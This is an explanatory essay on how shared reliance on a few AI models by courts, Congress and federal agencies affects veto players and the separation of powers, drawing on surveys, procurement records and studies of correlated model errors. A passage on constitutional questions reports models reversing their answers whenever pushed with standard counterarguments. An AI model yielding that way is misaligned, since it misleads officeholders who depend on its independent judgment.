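# Veto players and the separation of powers when officeholders rely on the same AI systems

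## What are veto players and separated powers meant to protect, and what do they assume?

The separation of powers divides a government's authority among distinct bodies. Usually, a legislature makes the laws, an executive carries them out, and courts decide disputes under them. Many constitutions add checks, which are rules that prevent one body's act from taking effect until another body agrees. In the United States, for example, a bill must pass both chambers of Congress, and the president can still veto it.

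The theory behind veto players and separated powers assumed that people in different bodies would think for themselves. Officeholders (judges, legislators, executive officials and agency heads, along with the staff who prepare their decisions) can now consult large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A handful of companies make the leading models. How much this matters depends on what divided power was meant to achieve, and there is more than one answer to that.

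Cass Sunstein's *The Separation of Powers Is a They, Not an It* (2025) counts six separations, because each of the three branches must keep out of the work of the other two. The reasons vary. Legislators should not judge their own statutes, since a Congress that has just voted for a law is unlikely to find it unconstitutional. Legislators should not prosecute either, because if Congress makes something a crime and a separate branch decides whether to charge anyone, a citizen faces punishment only when both branches agree. The US Constitution combines these separations with checks and balances, which Sunstein treats as distinct. For example, the Senate tries impeachments, which is judicial work.

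Sunstein defends all six but grants that none is a logical truth, because they rest on empirical guesses about how institutions will behave. If the executive is corrupt or beholden to private groups, for example, the second layer may do more harm than good. Such guesses can become outdated when the institutions change how they work.

### The vocabulary of vetoes

In *Veto Players* (2002), George Tsebelis defines a veto player as any person or body whose agreement is necessary to change policy. The status quo is the policy that stays in force unless they agree to change it. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), Tsebelis counts one veto player in Greece (the parliament) and three in the United States (the House, the Senate and the president, whose veto can be overridden by two-thirds majorities in both chambers). Veto players can arise from politics as well as from constitutions.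 For example, a party that joins a governing coalition typically gains a veto along with its ministries ("Veto Players," in *Formal Models of Domestic Politics*, 2013).

A veto point differs slightly from a veto player, in that it is a stage in the procedure at which someone can stop a measure, whoever that is. The final vote in the Senate is a veto point, and the majority that controls the Senate is a veto player. One disciplined party can control several veto points at once, in which case a bill faces fewer obstacles than the constitution lists. Tsebelis compares institutions to shells, whose effects depend on who occupies them.

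A shared house can illustrate the remaining terms. Ruth, Omar and Jan have agreed to change the thermostat only if all three consent. It is set to 17 degrees. Ruth wants 19, Omar 20 and Jan 23, and each prefers temperatures closer to their own favourite.

- The winset is the set of options that every veto player prefers to the status quo. Ruth will accept anything above 17 and below 21, because those settings are all nearer to 19 than 17 is. Omar's range runs up to 23 and Jan's up to 29. All three ranges overlap between 17 and 21, so that is the winset.
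- The core is the set of options that the veto players cannot agree to leave once they are there. Here it runs from 19 to 23. If the thermostat stood at 20, Ruth would want it lower and Jan would want it higher, and it would stay at 20 for good.
- The agenda setter is whoever chooses the proposal that the others must take or leave. With the thermostat back at 17, Ruth would propose 19 and get it. Jan would propose a shade under 21 and get that. The vetoes are the same in both cases, and the house ends up almost two degrees warmer because a different person made the offer.

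(Omar's veto, as it happens, makes no difference to any of this, since his favourite lies between the other two. Tsebelis calls such a player absorbed.)

In *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), an early statement of the theory, Tsebelis argues that change becomes harder with more veto players, greater distance between them, and more internal agreement within each one. Distance is the easiest of these to overlook, because no constitution mentions it. If Jan came to prefer 20 degrees, all three people in the house would still have a veto, but the core would shrink from four degrees to one.

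People can want different policies because their values differ or because their beliefs differ. Values are what someone wants to bring about, and beliefs are what they think a policy will bring about. Together, these determine which policy the person prefers. Jan may care more about warmth than about money, which is a difference in values. But suppose Ruth thinks each extra degree adds £150 a year to the bill, and Jan thinks it adds £40. They could care about warmth and money in the same proportions and still disagree about where to set the dial. A veto depends only on which policy someone prefers, but some of the purposes people have claimed for vetoes depend much more on the source of the disagreement.

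### Three purposes

The classic statements are in *The Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays from 1787 and 1788 in which Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay urged New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. In *The Federalist 73* (1788), Hamilton defends the president's veto on three separate grounds.

Vetoes make change hard. Hamilton more or less concedes the objection that a power to block bad laws can also block good ones. But he thinks losing a few good laws is acceptable, because he considers constant changes in the law the greatest blemish on American government. Madison, in *The Federalist 62* (1788), also lists "the facility and excess of law-making" among the diseases of the time. Tsebelis doesn't take a side. He observes that anyone who likes the status quo will like stability, while anyone living under a bad regime will want a system that can change quickly.

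Veto players will block a bill if they prefer sufficiently different policies, whether the disagreement comes from their beliefs, their values, or something else. If they all prefer the same policy, their vetoes won't stop it.

Hamilton's "primary inducement" for the veto was to let the president defend the office against the legislature. Madison made this purpose famous in *The Federalist 51* (1788). He argues that each department should have "a will of its own", so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others. They should also not depend on the others for their pay because, as Hamilton put it, "a power over a man's support is a power over his will". Once their independence is secure, Madison expects officeholders to guard their own powers out of self-interest, so that ambition counteracts ambition. A second legislative chamber also helps, because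 a plot against the public then has to corrupt two bodies instead of one. Madison thinks this is less likely the more the two differ in "genius", meaning character.

This purpose depends mainly on officeholders' values. They have to want different things, and in particular each has to want their own institution to keep its power. It also depends a little on their beliefs, though Madison doesn't dwell on the point, because rivals have to notice an encroachment before they can resist it. Even an ambitious president will sign a bill if he thinks it leaves the powers of his office intact.

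The last purpose is to catch mistakes. Hamilton calls it secondary, but his account of how it works is the most exact of the three. He argues that the more often a measure is examined, and the more diverse the situations of the people examining it, the smaller the danger of errors caused by haste or shared passion. Bad views are far less likely to "infect" every part of the government at the same moment than to mislead each part in turn. Madison thought such errors common and blamed most of the early American governments' blunders on "the heads rather than the hearts" of the people responsible. He also complained that American constitutions had paid too little attention to knowledge of means, as opposed to good intentions about ends, which is very nearly the distinction between beliefs and values.

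People don't need conflicting interests to catch each other's mistakes. Two doctors who both want the patient to recover can still correct each other, provided that the second examines the patient and doesn't just read the first one's notes. This works only if the examiners go wrong on different cases. A family of mathematical results called jury theorems shows how much a group's accuracy depends on avoiding correlated error, a tendency to be wrong on the same cases more often than chance would produce.

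So a government can keep some of these protections and lose others. If the same party controls two chambers that each have their own expert staff, the chambers will do little to slow legislation or resist a president of that party, but one may well spot a drafting error that the other missed. If bitterly opposed parties control the chambers but both rely on the same mistaken budget forecast, they will block each other without finding the mistake.

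None of the three purposes requires as much disagreement as possible. Madison wanted the two chambers to be as unlike as they could be while still allowing "a due harmony in all proper measures". If two bodies are deadlocked only because one has its facts wrong, ending the deadlock with better information seems like a gain. Only the stability argument gives any reason to regret this, and that reason is weak.

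### From the developer to the officeholder's question

President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) defines a large language model as a generative AI model, trained on vast and diverse datasets, that produces natural-language responses to what users type. A developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google makes one by feeding an enormous quantity of text through a network of numbers and adjusting them until the network predicts well what comes next. Further training steers the model towards some kinds of answer and away from others. Some developers publish a model specification, which states how the model should behave. Anthropic calls its specification a constitution.

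Officeholders rarely use an AI model directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines one or more models with a chat interface, web access, and filters on inputs and outputs. Another company can build its own product on top. The report's example is a customer-service chatbot that runs on a different firm's AI, and legal research and bill-drafting tools can work the same way. The vendor, the company that sells the product, usually adds a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question and that the user may never see.

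The result is a chain in which people make choices at several points. The developer picks the training data and decides what counts as a good answer. The vendor writes the system prompt and selects the documents that the product can search. The executive order tells federal agencies to buy only models that meet its standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and it lets vendors be open about their models by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations. Russell Vought (2025), director of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, followed up with a memorandum to the heads of departments and agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) raises the reverse concern, that vendors who build and maintain the systems agencies depend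 on could gain leverage over those agencies.

The last choice, how to word the question, belongs to the person asking. Andrew Coan and Harry Surden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, found that language models' answers to constitutional questions are highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt and to counterarguments. Two judges who frame the same dispute differently may therefore get different answers from the same model. This somewhat eases the worry about uniformity, but it also weakens the hope that a model can serve as a neutral authority.

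*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate by Tully and colleagues that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, accounted for 88% of business use of language models through programming interfaces, which let other firms' software call on a model. The figure covers companies, and public bodies may buy differently. Still, with so few major suppliers, a court and a ministry could sign contracts with two unrelated vendors whose products run on the same model. A shared adviser, in this sense, is one AI system, or a few similar ones, that officeholders in different branches consult, whether or not they know they share it.

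### Advice, drafting and delegation

Officeholders can rely on such a system for advice, for drafting or, most heavily, for the decision itself. When the system advises, it suggests and a person decides. An article in Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security, quotes a description of this arrangement in business, where the system offers a decision or a set of options to a human with their own expertise, and argues that it would suit a president equally well. When the system drafts, it writes the opinion, bill or regulation, and the officeholder edits and signs it. The officeholder still has the last word, but starts from the system's framing and has to find a reason to depart from it. When the decision is delegated, the system's output takes effect without anyone exercising judgment on the particular case.

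The boundaries are clear on paper but may not be in an office with a large backlog. An official who signs every draft without reading it has delegated the decision, even if this doesn't count as delegation under the procedure manual.

When officeholders use AI for advice and drafting, their legal veto powers do not change. The Senate can still reject a bill, the president can return it, and a court can strike it down, but their reasons for doing so may now come from one source. In the shared house, this is like Ruth, Omar and Jan all starting to read the cost of heating off the same meter. They have one less thing to quarrel about if the meter is right, but if it is wrong, all three are wrong together, and having three vetoes will not help them discover the error.

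*LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) applies the same reasoning to legal institutions, borrowing the term "algorithmic monoculture" from Kleinberg and Raghavan. An algorithm may be more accurate than every alternative when one institution adopts it, yet lower the overall quality of decisions when all of them do, because they then fail on the same cases. This theoretical argument applies most directly to catching mistakes. Shared advice could also bring the branches' preferred policies closer together or make the branches less ready to defend their own powers, but those are separate questions.

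Existing law requires judges to exercise independent judgment, but it addresses deference to agencies, an older danger than reliance on the same AI system. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which Sunstein discusses, the US Supreme Court held that judges must use their own judgment to decide what a statute means, and may no longer defer to an agency's reading merely because it is reasonable. Suppose an agency's lawyers ask a model what an ambiguous clause means and write their regulation accordingly. When the regulation is challenged, the judge's clerk asks the same model the same question and gets the same answer. The judge finds the answer persuasive and upholds the regulation without ever deferring to the agency.

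## How far do judges, legislators and agencies already use the same AI systems?

The example of the clerk and the agency's lawyers applies only if both offices use the same AI model. Buying the same model, at least, is now easy. In September 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing deals for the US government, announced a 27-month agreement that lets the executive, Congress and the courts use OpenAI's ChatGPT models at half price. A year earlier, GSA (2025) had announced that Anthropic would offer its Claude models to all three branches for $1.

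Judges have been much slower to adopt AI than officials in Congress and the executive branch. Penta Group, a consulting firm, surveyed 2,060 policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies, and six in ten said they used AI at least daily, according to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026).

### Courts

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 judges serving in the federal bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals courts. The questionnaire, emailed in December 2025, received 112 replies. Just over 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use (30%), followed by document review (15.5%). Five judges said they used AI to inform decisions, and two said they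 used it to make them.

These figures are less reliable than they look. When the researchers listed products by name, 38.4% of judges said they had never used any of them at work, but 51% ticked "I don't use AI in my work" when given a list of tasks. Fifteen judges, including three who used a product every week, reported using one and then said they didn't use AI. Perhaps they forgot, or didn't think of a feature inside familiar legal software as AI. One judge mentioned looking at Gemini, Google's model, when it pops up in an ordinary web search.

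Judges also answered on behalf of their clerks and other staff. They thought their staff used AI for research somewhat more than they did themselves (39.8%), though a few admitted they didn't know. A fifth of judges forbid AI in their chambers, a third allow it, and about a quarter have no official policy. (One judge uses no AI tools but has a spouse who does, and who passes on the findings.)

With 112 replies, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, assuming the judges who answered resemble those who didn't. Judges enthusiastic about AI may have been more likely to reply. Only six appeals judges responded, and the survey excluded the Supreme Court. This gap matters because challenges to many federal regulations go straight to an appeals court. The sample also had no state judges, who are most of the country's judges.

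### Congress

In a March 2026 memo, the office of the Senate's sergeant at arms, which manages the chamber's technology, approved three chatbots for work with Senate data: ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word and Excel. Every Senate employee gets Copilot Chat and a free licence for one of the other two, according to the memo, which appears in full in 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use*. According to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*, Senate staff had been allowed to experiment with chatbots since 2023, but these were the first they could use with official Senate data.

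The House has approved the same three and Claude. AEI's *Can Congress Use AI* points out that aides from different offices may not have access to the same tools. The House bought 6,000 Copilot licences in 2025, and about half were in use by August 2026, according to a Washington Post investigation published that month, which also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*. In June the House also released a secure chatbot to all its staff. The House Chief Administrative Officer's *Semiannual Report* (2026) calls it the House's first premium AI product for the whole institution.

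The Post's reporters interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and staffers about how they use these tools. One Republican aide uses Copilot to write amendments to spending bills, and his subcommittee has used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write the questions for them. While working on a housing bill, Representative Mike Flood asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying up family homes. An aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's answer into the summary of an amendment to the annual defence bill and left in the words "Claude responded". House guidance prohibits staff from using AI to finalise legislation, but nobody the reporters asked could name a case where it was enforced.

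People familiar with the House's operations told the Post that the House was hurrying because Congress had to keep pace with the executive in order to oversee it. If they are right, rivalry between the branches is one reason they are moving towards the same tools.

Quartz (2026) reports a CNBC analysis of House payments in the year to March 2026, which found $113,740 going to identifiable AI vendors. About 88% went to ChatGPT and the rest to Claude. These sums are small because they exclude free accounts and AI tools bundled into larger contracts, including Copilot. Democratic offices spent more than three times as much as Republican ones, but in Penta's survey Republicans were more likely to use AI daily (69% against 57%). Spending on separate subscriptions is evidently a poor measure of who uses AI.

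In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker analysed the Congressional Record and the text of bills, and found widespread AI use but no difference in the bills members proposed. Speeches written with AI, however, were substantially more socially progressive, even after Decker controlled for the legislator's ideology.

### Agencies

Most federal agencies must report their uses of AI to the Office of Management and Budget. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 use cases from 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. Agencies named a version of Copilot in 102 use cases and Claude in 25. The administration has since ordered agencies to stop using Claude after a dispute with Anthropic.

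The total is hard to interpret. A single use case might be a telephone bot at one call centre or a chatbot for an entire department, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how many officials use AI or how often. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies don't have to report their use cases. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that use remains concentrated in a handful of large agencies. The polling firm Gallup has better figures on individual workers, although they cover the whole American public sector. It found that 43% of employees used AI at work in late 2025, and 21% used it frequently.

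The Transportation Department plans to use Gemini to write regulations, and in December 2025 it demonstrated this to more than 100 employees, according to ProPublica, which drew on department records and interviews with six staff members. One person who attended said the presenter claimed that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. The presenter typed in a topic and got back something resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency sets out a planned regulation. One staff member recalled that it seemed to lack the text of the regulation.

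At a later meeting, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said it shouldn't take more than 20 minutes to get a draft rule out of Gemini. His goal was to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. He told colleagues that the rule didn't need to be perfect or even very good, only "good enough."

One employee got the impression that staff would only proofread, which would put the department somewhere between drafting with AI and delegating to it. Most of this was still a plan when ProPublica reported it in early 2026, although a staffer said the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear" for the whole government. Two senior technology officials in the administration were sceptical, and one attributed the claim to marketing.

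Ascher (2026) notes in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* that the Treasury has reported a tool that finds regulations to rescind and drafts the documents. Several agencies are developing tools to sort public comments on proposed rules.

State legislatures may rely on AI more heavily than Congress does, because many have little other support. Amber Hulse, a Republican in the South Dakota Senate, where lawmakers have no full-time staff, told the Post that she uses AI for policy research, constituent email, speeches and writing legislation. For legislators in her position, AI mostly provides advice they would otherwise lack, rather than replacing independent advice.

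The parliaments of India, Italy and Brazil were already using AI to transcribe and translate proceedings and to search legislative records when the US House had only 40 ChatGPT licences, according to Northeastern University's *How AI Can Help Reshape Congress*. Transcription software doesn't advise legislators how to vote, though a shared transcription error could still do some damage.

### The models underneath

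Product names don't reliably show whether two offices use the same AI system. Jones (2026), in *Continuing our momentum*, a post on Microsoft's public-sector blog, says the government version of Copilot runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for chat and GPT-5 for reasoning. A Senate employee who has Copilot and picks ChatGPT as the free extra tool therefore has two products that run on OpenAI's models.

Administrators can now switch on Claude in the government version of Copilot, with user access starting in August 2026, according to kurtsh's blog post *Anthropic models coming to Microsoft 365 Copilot Government Community Cloud (GCC)* (2026). Only people with paid licences are eligible, not those on the basic Copilot Chat.

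A single legal product can use models from several companies. CoCounsel, an AI assistant for lawyers, launched on OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *From capability to confidence*. Thomson Reuters, which now owns CoCounsel, has since moved towards Anthropic's models. Joel Hron, the company's chief technology officer, said in August 2026 that CoCounsel still relied mostly on Anthropic's Claude, as The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base* reports. He was discussing the launch of Thomson, which the company built on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Thomson is now the default for bulk document review in CoCounsel, according to Thomson Reuters' *CoCounsel Legal — August 2026 Releases* (2026). The same release added a setting for judges and their clerks that takes a neutral stance by default.

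So the survey of judges probably understates how many of them use Claude. Only one of the 112 reported using it by name, but 23 had used CoCounsel. (The survey predates Hron's remark by eight months, so the mix of models may have been different then.)

A single product can also use models from several developers. LexisNexis, which runs one of the two big American legal databases, was using models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral in its legal assistant in August 2025, according to LawNext's *LexisNexis Launches Protégé General AI* (2025). Its general-purpose assistant offers models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and LexisNexis' *General AI in Lexis+® with Protégé* describes a mode that picks one for each task, so two clerks who type the same question into the same product could get answers from different developers' models.

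The AI tool that judges use most is the research assistant in Westlaw, a large legal database owned by Thomson Reuters. *Meet Thomson* says that the company uses several models and matches them to the task, but neither it nor the August release notes name the model behind Westlaw's research assistant.

The table shows the share of judges who had ever used each product at work, from Jaitley and colleagues, and the developers of the product's underlying models. The companies or reporters named these developers between August 2025 and August 2026.

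| Product | Federal judges who had used it | Also in official use or approved in | Developer of the underlying model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI research | 38.4% | | Not named |
| ChatGPT | 28.6% | House, Senate | OpenAI |
| CoCounsel | 20.6% | | Mostly Anthropic; Thomson Reuters (from Alibaba's Qwen) for one feature |
| Copilot | 15.2% | House, Senate, agencies | OpenAI; Anthropic optional on paid government licences |
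| Gemini | 15.2% | House, Senate, Transportation Department | Google |
| Lexis AI tools | 8.1% | | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral |
| Claude | 0.9% | House | Anthropic |

### From shared tools to shared decisions

Almost all of these figures count use, which can be trivial. Senator Elizabeth Warren looks up demographic information on ChatGPT, and the Republican aide has Copilot write his amendments. A survey would count both as users. Penta came closer to measuring reliance by asking whether AI informs people's perspective on a topic. In 2026, 27% said it did, up from 17% the year before. Those answers don't show whether AI changed anyone's mind or just supplied a statistic.

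The figures can also understate AI's influence, because officeholders who never use a chatbot still read what other people write with one. Several judges in the survey complained of briefs with false citations that seemed to come from AI. Marci Harris, whose nonprofit trains congressional staff, says in the Quartz article that lobbyists and constituents are using AI to send longer and more detailed material to congressional offices.

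None of these surveys, inventories or spending records follows a decision from one branch to the next, so they can't show how often the same AI system has influenced both a decision and another branch's review of it. A rough calculation suggests that this is still uncommon in court. If the Transportation Department drafted a rule with Gemini and someone challenged it, the judge probably wouldn't be a Gemini user, since only 15.2% of the judges surveyed had ever used it at work and three of the 112 used it weekly or more. Unless clerks use Gemini far more than their judges realise, most such rules would come before a chamber that hasn't consulted it about them. Overlap between Congress and the agencies is much more likely, because both use Copilot and their staff use AI more often than judges do. The figures for judges are a year old and may be out of date.

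The three branches shared sources of information long before AI, and the separation of powers has never required otherwise. Their lawyers have searched Westlaw and Lexis for decades, many of them went to the same law schools, and both chambers of Congress get background briefings from the Congressional Research Service (CRS). But a traditional database search returns a list of cases, from which two lawyers can draw opposite conclusions, while a chatbot also supplies a conclusion and the reasons for it. Law schools employ professors who disagree with each other, and the CRS has its own analysts and standards. When the CRS tried using AI to summarise bills, less than 3% of the results met those standards, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026). Its director responded by asking Congress for $1.6 million for AI-focused staff and a specialised model. The older shared sources may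 therefore become another route to the same few models, as Lexis and CoCounsel already are.

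## Do these AI systems give different officeholders the same answers?

Sharing an AI model matters only if officeholders who ask it the same thing get the same answer. Their answers sometimes differ because they depend on the wording of the question and partly on chance. Two offices that use models from rival companies may still get the same answer, including the same mistake.

The worry about shared mistakes, or algorithmic monoculture, goes back to a model of hiring that Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan published in 2021. In the model, two employers choose from the same applicants. Each can use its own recruiter or an algorithm that ranks applicants more accurately than either recruiter, so each has good reason to pick the algorithm. But if both pick it, an applicant it underrates loses out with both employers, while two recruiters might have underrated different people.

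In that model, employers automatically share the ranking algorithm's errors because it gives them all the same list. Because a chatbot can give two people different answers, researchers have to measure how often its errors repeat across users.

### The same model, asked twice

A single model can give opposite answers to the same hard legal question. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Blair-Stanek and Van Durme condensed real cases into 500 questions about which party should win, each with the facts and the competing legal arguments. They put each question to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 repeatedly, with identical wording and the randomness setting at zero. All three models sometimes named different winners for the same question.

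The models date from 2024, and the questions were deliberately difficult. Still, in a close case an agency's lawyer and a judge's clerk might get different answers from the same model by chance. That would keep them from agreeing automatically, but it's a poor substitute for independent judgment, because a random answer gives the court no information about the law.

Models repeat themselves more when a question has many acceptable answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots and collected 50 answers to each from every model, using settings meant to encourage variety. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

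Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that that comparison makes the result look stronger than it is. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. Using the original study's data, they found that pairs of answers with different ideas still had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained.

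Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. People have made the same comparison since Heraclitus, and neither team has a reliable set of human answers to the same requests, so nobody knows whether the models are more uniform than people would be. A legislative aide who asks for ways to shorten hospital waiting lists is also asking an open-ended question and may well get the same first suggestion as an aide in the other chamber, although this is an extrapolation from requests for metaphors and slogans.

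### Models from different companies

Two accurate models agree most of the time because both are right, so *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. It uses results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On HELM, which had 71 models and 14,042 questions, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. On the other, run by the company Hugging Face, which had 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

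Models' errors matched more often when the models came from the same company or were more accurate. On HELM, sharing a developer added about two percentage points to the rate of matching errors, while a rise of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added more than five. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, however, a shared developer added nearly seven points and accuracy little more than one. HELM is probably the better guide to what public offices buy, because many of its models are commercial, whereas Hugging Face's are open. If HELM's pattern holds, a court that switches from the agency's vendor to an equally good rival may not gain much independence.

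Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. The simplest version counts how often two models are both right or both wrong, and compares this with chance:

similarity = (observed match − match expected by chance) ÷ (1 − match expected by chance)

Two unrelated models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will both be right 81% of the time and both be wrong 1% of the time, so they should match on 82% of questions by chance. If they actually match on 91%, they score 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and perfect agreement. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by treating different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probability each model gave to every option. They applied it to 130 models, comparing each with others of similar accuracy from different developers,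 and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

But some questions are simply harder than others. Two pupils at different schools will both tend to miss the hardest question in an exam, and nobody would accuse them of copying. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two leaderboards with an allowance for the difficulty of each question and the pull of each wrong option. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. (Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 hiring model and Garg the leaderboard study, so this is criticism from inside the field.)

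Jo and colleagues' second experiment makes the result harder to interpret. They had estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot shared by all the models would look like a hard question. When they included only OpenAI's models, the correlation between them nearly disappeared, even though those models probably share some training. It returned as they added models from other companies. They conclude that the data can't settle which explanation is right.

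The cause of a shared mistake matters less for the separation of powers than for statistics. If a judge's AI repeats an agency's mistake, the court fails to correct it whatever the cause. The cause does matter for deciding whether AI made things worse, because human advisers might have made the same mistake on a question that is hard for everybody.

Results for newer models suggest that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two replies in 400 pairs from a standard test. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they fail on exactly the same items. Each model got about 32 pairs wrong. If their errors were independent, two models would both be wrong on two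 or three pairs, but the reported rate works out to about 20.

They also used small open models to estimate how hard each pair was. Correcting for difficulty barely changed the correlation among the leading models on this test, and reduced it only from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. This weakens the objection about difficulty but does not rule it out, since different things may be hard for small and large models.

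In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice legal questions. When models got the same question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The strongest models tended to give the same answers even when different companies made them. The answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 were more like those from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro than those from Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5.

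The questions themselves caused some of those shared errors. Several referred to a document that the models didn't have, one depended on a very recent ruling, and one contained a misprint. The models also had no internet access, whereas the research products that judges use can look up the law. Each multiple-choice question has only three wrong answers, so models that err are more likely to match than in ordinary use, where they write their own answers. Manrique and colleagues also collected written answers, in which only about half the cited legal provisions were correct, but they measured agreement between models only on the multiple-choice questions.

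Legislators and agencies also need predictions, such as how many people will claim a new benefit. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a cited range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. I would discount the size of this gap, because some shared error is unavoidable. If two forecasters both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, their errors will be identical on every toss.

 

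### Where the vendors differ

Models diverge more when a task requires weighing several things at once. *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of how commercial models read policy documents. The researchers gave each model the same scoring guide and asked how far a document concerned national security, safety, civil and human rights, competition, and economic resilience. They used 91 model policies and then checked the results on 883 other documents about AI governance.

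Researchers compared how three chatbots interpreted policy documents. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, typically gave more than 70% of the weight to a single dimension of a policy. ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely as Grok to recognise that a policy had several goals. One document was a Biden-era rule, since revoked, on which countries could get the most powerful American AI systems. When asked simply what the rule was about, all three chatbots said national security. When given a detailed checklist, ChatGPT and Claude also identified the rule's cybersecurity safeguards and audit requirements, while Grok still treated it mainly as an export control.

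The chatbots agreed when asked the plain question and differed only when someone asked as a trained analyst would. The one that differed is not on either chamber of Congress's approved list, while the House has approved both ChatGPT and Claude. Carvão and colleagues caution that they can't say whether the differences come from training, product design or hidden instructions, and that an update could remove or widen them.

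Different vendors' models also answer political questions differently. The Washington Post put such questions to six models in 2026 and classified the arguments in each answer as left-leaning, right-leaning or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 43%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 7% and presented both sides in the rest. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave exclusively left-leaning answers (40%) more often than right-leaning ones.

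An aide with ChatGPT and an aide with Gemini would therefore get noticeably different briefings on the death penalty or a wealth tax. But the models differed mostly in whether they gave both sides, and hardly at all in which side they favoured when they gave only one. The Decoder also points out that "left" and "right" are crude labels for topics where one position conflicts with the scientific consensus.

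AI models can give different results even on a routine task such as scoring documents. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) found that OpenAI's and Google's newer models agreed closely on sentiment, meaning how positive or negative a text is, with a correlation of 0.92, but the correlation was only 0.61 on another measure. Agencies that use AI to sort public comments could likewise get different results depending on which model they use.

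### The wording of the question and the user's own view

Two people using the same model can also get different answers if they question it differently. Coan and Surden gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus the questions from two Supreme Court cases, one on abortion and one on affirmative action in university admissions. The two models' results were very consistent with each other, but both models reversed their answers every time the researchers replied with standard counterarguments that any first-year law student could produce.

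Coan and Surden infer a "law of conservation of judgment". A judge who hands a constitutional question to a model still has to decide how to frame it, and that decision brings back the value judgments that the model seemed to remove. Framing also matters for narrower questions. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested models on the ordinary meaning of legal language (the sort of dispute in which a court must decide whether a scooter is a "vehicle") and found that they answered different versions of the same question inconsistently.

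Someone other than the officeholder can change the wording of a prompt. Harrison (2025) describes research by Andrew Hall and two coauthors at Stanford in which a small change to the prompt made many models take a more neutral political stance. A vendor could put such a change in the system prompt, so two products built on the same model might answer the same political question differently.

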